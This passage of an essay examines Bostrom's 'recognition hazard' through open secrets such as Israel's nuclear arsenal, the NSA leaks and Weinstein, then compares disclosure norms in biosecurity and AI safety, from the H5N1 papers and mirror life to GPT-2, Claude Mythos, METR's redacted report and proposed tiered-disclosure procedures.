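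The pretence has weakened further but not ended. When Castro questioned Rubio at an open hearing in June, Rubio answered that "most of the world assesses that they do". CNN called this perhaps the frankest public statement by any US diplomat on the matter, though Rubio was still describing what other people believe. On 10 November, the researchers Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle published a new estimate of about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. According to Israel National News' *Study* (2026), Israel may have enough plutonium for 160 to 250, but the researchers think it keeps some in reserve. They also described the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, whose purpose is unknown. Their work adds facts but is not an acknowledgement by Israel, which still had not confirmed or denied having the weapons in late November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear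 arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*.

If the defenders are right, an announcement would harm people throughout the Middle East, most of whom have no say in the policy. If the critics are right, silence is already harming people in the region, along with Israeli citizens who can't openly debate the weapons their government holds in their name. The evidence doesn't settle the question, because Olmert's slip was too easy to retract and nobody has tried a stronger acknowledgment.

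### Leaked documents and American hypocrisy

In late 2013, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore applied this kind of reasoning to a whole foreign policy in "The End of Hypocrisy", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, had leaked a large collection of diplomatic cables in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had just exposed the agency's surveillance programmes. Farrell and Finnemore argued that the leaks did damage mainly by documenting what other governments had mostly known or suspected.

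They argue that other countries accept American leadership partly because they see the rules the United States promotes, such as respect for law and an open internet, as legitimate. Washington sometimes breaks those rules, and its allies, who benefit from the arrangement, have usually ignored it. Once a newspaper has printed the documents, an allied leader can't ignore the violation without seeming weak or complicit to voters. Washington also finds it harder to shame other countries. American officials had been pressing China over its hacking when Snowden's documents showed how much hacking the United States did itself.

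In September 2013, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postponed a state visit to Washington after reports that the US National Security Agency had spied on her communications. The publicity seems to have forced this response. Brazilian officials almost certainly assumed already that the United States spied on their country, but Rousseff now had to justify her reaction to the public.

One reply is that allies work with the United States because it suits them, and that they still had their reasons after the leaks. Rousseff did go to Washington in 2015, and Germany went on sharing intelligence after learning that the agency had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. This is good evidence against any prediction that American influence would collapse, but weaker evidence that the leaks did no harm, since a leader may have to stage a quarrel that neither side wants and reconcile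 later. A more basic problem for Farrell and Finnemore is that the leaks also revealed much that was new. Someone who assumes that all large states spy may still be shocked to learn whose phone they tapped, and it is hard to say how much of the anger came from having the spying confirmed and how much from the new details.

The case also divides people over whether the pretence deserved protection. In the H-Diplo exchange, Schuessler asks whether hypocrisy might be better than candour if candour means openly breaking with norms worth keeping. A government that lies about spying on its friends at least concedes that it shouldn't do so. Farrell and Finnemore would have preferred Washington to act more in line with its rhetoric, leaving less for a leaker to expose, rather than simply guard its secrets better. The US government lost face, while people whose communications it was collecting had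 reason to welcome the news.

### Harvey Weinstein

For years, people in the film business joked about the producer Harvey Weinstein's treatment of women. When the comedian Seth MacFarlane announced the Oscar nominations in 2013, he told the five nominees for best supporting actress that they no longer had to pretend to be attracted to Weinstein. The audience laughed, so many of them must have understood. Such a joke lets people show they know something without obliging anyone to act on it.

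On 5 October 2017, Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey of *The New York Times* reported that Harvey Weinstein had reached settlements with at least eight women over allegations of sexual harassment and unwanted contact. Five days later in *The New Yorker*, Ronan Farrow reported the accounts of 13 women, three of whom said Weinstein had raped them. Sixteen current and former executives and assistants at Weinstein's companies told Farrow they had witnessed or known of unwanted advances. Weinstein denied any non-consensual sex. His company dismissed him within three days of the first article, and a Los Angeles jury convicted him of rape in 2022.

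The reporting ended an open secret, but it also revealed new facts. Many people who had heard that Weinstein was a bully who sought sex in exchange for roles had not heard about rape, and few could have known about the settlements, whose terms were meant to keep the women quiet. The articles also gave names, dates and documents. We therefore can't attribute Weinstein's fall to acknowledgement alone. His colleagues may have dropped him because they could no longer pretend not to know, because they had learned how bad his conduct was, or because they feared being next in the newspapers.

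Acknowledgement itself probably did affect other victims. A woman who accused Weinstein alone risked her career, and each public account made the next one safer. Dozens of women came forward in the following weeks.

Weinstein was harmed most when the secret ended, losing his position and then his freedom. Some of his employees suffered too, since the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. The women he could no longer reach benefited. The open secret had been most dangerous to people who didn't know it, such as a young actress who accepted a meeting in a hotel room because nobody had told her what much of the industry knew. Insiders could warn their friends privately, but those warnings didn't protect people without such connections.

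### Harm to whom?

When the harm is justified, as it was for Weinstein, Bostrom would call it a risk only from the wrongdoer's point of view. By this reasoning, the 2017 articles were a recognition hazard for Weinstein and perhaps for nobody else. This raises the suspicion that "recognition hazard" is a respectable name for the losses of people who can no longer benefit from a pretence.

There are good reasons for the suspicion. The definition covers any release of information that could ruin a social fiction, so it includes an abuser's fiction as well as a kind one. The people best placed to warn of the danger are also those who most want silence. Weinstein could have truthfully said that exposure would put his employees out of work, and a government can always say that candour would embarrass its allies. People harmed by the silence may not know there is a secret, so insiders don't hear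 from them when weighing the harms. Having a term for the harm of speaking but none for the harm of silence therefore tends to favour whoever is already being protected.

In Bostrom's example, neither gentleman is exploiting the other, and both would be worse off if a third man blurted out the truth. Truman's silence served Truman, but if Carson is right, it also protected Koreans, Chinese, Russians and Americans who would have died in a larger war, nearly all of whom knew nothing about the arrangement. Harm to a guilty person is still harm, even when exposing them is worthwhile.

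"Recognition hazard" describes a real harm once we name the people a disclosure would hurt, and we can then ask whether they deserve protection from it. One test is whether the people outside the pretence would agree to it if they understood it. The actress on her way to the hotel would not. American voters in 1951 might have agreed to keep quiet about the Soviet pilots, but Truman could not have asked them without revealing the secret.

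## What disclosure norms in biosecurity and AI safety guard against

Biologists and AI developers who discover something dangerous share Truman's difficulty, since they cannot consult the public about a secret without giving it away. Both fields deal with this through disclosure norms, which are rules or customs about what to publish, to whom, when and in how much detail. People in both fields often defend these norms by citing information hazards, but rarely have recognition hazards in mind.

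Disclosure norms in biosecurity and AI safety mostly guard against two other types of hazard in Bostrom's catalogue. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable developer may work out the rest. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. Attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to something dangerous that is already available, also matters in both fields.

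### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The virus rarely spreads from person to person, but it has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. Both submitted papers to leading journals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. After months of international meetings and some revisions to the papers, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

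The board was trying to contain a data hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that opponents of publication feared the sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain, while supporters wanted the people who monitor bird flu to know which changes to look for. Redaction could not contain the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already announced that such a strain could be made.

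The dispute also created an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. They give two earlier examples of well-meant attention encouraging weapons programmes. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began developing them. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

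Withholding data can hurt defenders too. In 2013, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment and made it harder to find out that the danger was smaller than it looked. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins.

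Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about such problems before an experiment begins, then releasing the results in whatever way most disadvantages likely attackers. The best way depends on who those attackers are. Publishing an easy finding adds little risk if they are a few sophisticated groups, who would probably discover it themselves. It can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because most of them would never have discovered it on their own.

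### Acting before there is anything to withhold

Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. Nobody has made one, but in theory one could threaten life throughout the world. In December 2024, the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life", along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Adamala had previously worked towards making a mirror cell.

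Publishing the warning about mirror life carried an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because it could suggest mirror life to a reader looking for a weapon who might never have thought of it. But the people most likely to create mirror life were well-meaning scientists who did not know the danger, and only a public warning could reach them all. The scientists who published it thought the technology was at least a decade away, so funders and governments had time to act and an attacker had no method to copy. There was no recognition hazard, because most of the intended readers were unaware of the risk, not pretending to be unaware.

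The US government has since gone further and tried to stop some hazardous research. A policy approved on 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules on risky pathogen research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official page of ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The old rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new ones are based on the potential consequences of the research.

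The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research ends federal funding for seven categories of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more contagious or more harmful, and bars federal money for mirror life, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also says that researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be shut out of new federal life-science grants for up to five years. A new government board will review doubtful proposals. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was planned to start in mid-November and did not yet cover private funding. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government chose to monitor developments in biology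 that uses AI instead of banning funding for it.

Much of this policy guards against laboratory accidents, which are not information hazards, since a virus can escape from a laboratory that publishes nothing. Where the policy does concern information, it deals with data and idea hazards by preventing anyone from producing the data. Bostrom also mentions this option, noting that a society that invests less in discovering certain things has less to suppress.

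If the research stops, nobody gets its benefits either. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that shutting down such research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper with Lewis, accused the government of trying to chill all research on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the wording was so uncertain that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

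### From GPT-2 to Mythos

AI developers had their own dispute over publication in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2. The company held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce large numbers of fake reviews, comments and news articles. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and it can't run without them. OpenAI then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

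Withholding the weights was a response to a data hazard, since OpenAI had publicly described what the model could do. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that this was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his team's model, he argued that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

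Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the software maker first and publish later. This works well because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. But some weaknesses have no cheap fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that openness would improve security less in AI than in computer security.

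Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders, and also how many people would look for a defence, whether one exists and how easily it would spread. Researchers often excuse publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

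Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembles ordinary software disclosure more than the GPT-2 release did. Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Defenders could use this head start because software flaws can be patched. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published that June, the research group Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic announced the ability openly because the danger it was guarding against was a data hazard, namely the working attacks that the model might supply. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

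Anthropic had a different worry when it redacted a report by METR, an independent evaluator, in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Bostrom would call this a competitiveness hazard if the danger is that rivals catch up, or a development hazard if faster progress is dangerous whoever makes it. In either case, the risk came from data and ideas that other developers did not have.

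### Why redaction cannot protect an open secret

In all these AI cases, the organizations acknowledged the awkward fact and held back the details. OpenAI said its model could write convincing text, Anthropic said Mythos could hack, and METR published its conclusion about faster progress. Someone trying to avoid a recognition hazard would have to prevent the announcement instead, but could leave the details with everyone who already had them.

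A simplified version of Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning shows why. Roughly, the harm that publication adds through misuse is

(chance that attackers lack the knowledge) × (chance that they can use it once they have it) × (damage if they do).

Suppose publication has a 60% chance of informing someone who lacked the knowledge, that person has a 10% chance of using it to cause harm, and the damage would be 100 units. Publication then adds an expected harm of 6 units. Removing the most useful details might cut the second chance to 1% and the expected harm to 0.6. With an open secret, everyone concerned already has the knowledge, so the first chance and the expected harm are both zero even without redaction. Any harm from acknowledging the secret must come from people no longer being able to pretend they don't know it, which the formula leaves out.

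Suppose everybody in a laboratory knows that the staff routinely ignore a safety rule. An inspector could remove every name, date and procedure from a report, but the sentence "Staff here ignore the rule" would still end the pretence that they follow it. Sending the report only to trusted insiders would avoid that, but they would learn nothing new. Delaying the report would work for a while, because nobody would have openly acknowledged the problem yet.

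The term "recognition hazard" seems to be almost unused in either field. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats Bostrom's definition, and LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard* reproduces his table of types. Lewis and colleagues take their definition of an information hazard from Bostrom but apply it to findings that someone could misuse. That focus is sensible in biology, where publishing a dangerous method is a much greater risk than acknowledging an open secret.

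### When private worries become public

The closest thing to a recognition hazard in AI safety arises when people who have privately told colleagues that AI might kill everyone say so in public. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers said that people found such worries hard to voice, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them.

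This was only partly an open secret. Some of the signatories had talked publicly about the danger for years. Other researchers may have kept quiet because they didn't know how many of their colleagues agreed, like the members of the family in which everyone secretly dislikes the president's immigration policy. Such people, and much of the public, learned something new from the list of names.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that public attention to the risk then surged. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led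 the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

People who would rather keep such worries private can argue that the public might panic, or that governments and rival companies might race to build a technology its own makers call very powerful. Neither danger is mainly a recognition hazard. People who panic have learned something, and when the warnings lead a government to join the race, the harm comes from an idea or attention hazard, much as it did with Japan after the Geneva Protocol.

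Public acknowledgement can also do harm by forcing insiders to respond. An engineer who privately shares Coxon's fears can keep working at Anthropic without explaining why. Once a colleague has publicly resigned over the same fears, friends and journalists will ask the engineer why they stay. Some of the most careful staff may then feel obliged to leave, and the companies may carry on without them. If those staff had been making the models safer, this recognition hazard would harm people well outside the companies.

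Public acknowledgment may help worried people act together. An engineer who leaves alone loses a job and changes little, so each has a reason to wait for the others. In October 2026, Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. Such an appeal gives them a time to leave and some reason to expect that others will too. It may or may not be wise to leave, since the departures Bengio wants would also leave the companies with fewer careful staff.

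The evidence from 2023 gives little support to either the worst fears or the best hopes. No panic followed the statement. The companies were already competing fiercely after ChatGPT launched in 2022, so the statement can hardly have started the race. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have made that easier, but the companies whose leaders had signed the statement kept building more powerful models. Knowing that others are worried is evidently not enough to make a company stop while it still expects its competitors to continue.

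### Who decides what is too dangerous to say

People who hold secrets have reasons of their own to call them hazardous. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in an essay on national security that access to secrets gives insiders status and is often the main source of their power, so it is "not surprising" that they see publication as a danger. Kantrowitz thought a country that was open in peacetime would end up militarily stronger even if its rivals kept their secrets. Bostrom agrees that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and says the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He adds that the strongest reason for near-total openness may itself be an information hazard, the risk that people who allow themselves convenient exceptions will wear away the norm of telling the truth.

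AI companies are open to the same suspicion, because a finding that would help a competitor is also commercially valuable. Anthropic's reason for its redactions may have been sincere, but readers of the METR report could not check it against the evidence. METR could, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access. Companies have also not always had written rules on disclosure. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) found that the "infohazard policy" the AI company Conjecture published in 2022 left difficult decisions to an appointed coordinator, with no accountability for mistakes, and that no other company had published such a policy.

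Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a stricter procedure, so that hazard claims do not become a cover for "selective opacity". It starts with a ladder of four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Code, data and results to everyone |
| 1 | A public version without the dangerous details, with a recorded reason for the omissions |
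| 2 | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who can check the work |
| 3 | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

The lead researcher cannot choose a level alone. A committee that includes a safety reviewer with no connection to the study must record who could misuse the material, how likely and harmful misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level applies and when to review the decision. If any of these is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the committee members, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

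*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, also calls for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", so the general approach has some wider support. Navaie's procedure remains a proposal. Companies could produce impressive paperwork with little substance, and a company that adopted the rules alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and regulators to require the rules.

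A public log works well for data hazards because a company can announce that it has withheld a set of attack instructions until next June without helping anyone carry out the attack. It does not work for recognition hazards. If the laboratory in the earlier example logged that it was withholding a statement about its staff ignoring a safety rule, the log entry would itself be the acknowledgement. A vaguer entry would give outsiders nothing to contest. The committee would also struggle with its first task, because acknowledging an open secret can do harm even if nobody misuses the secret.

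The outside reviewer and the re-evaluation date could still help. A reviewer who gains nothing from the pretence could privately ask who is suffering while it lasts and who would suffer if it ended, and insist on a second review a year later. But the public would have to trust that reviewer without knowing the secret.
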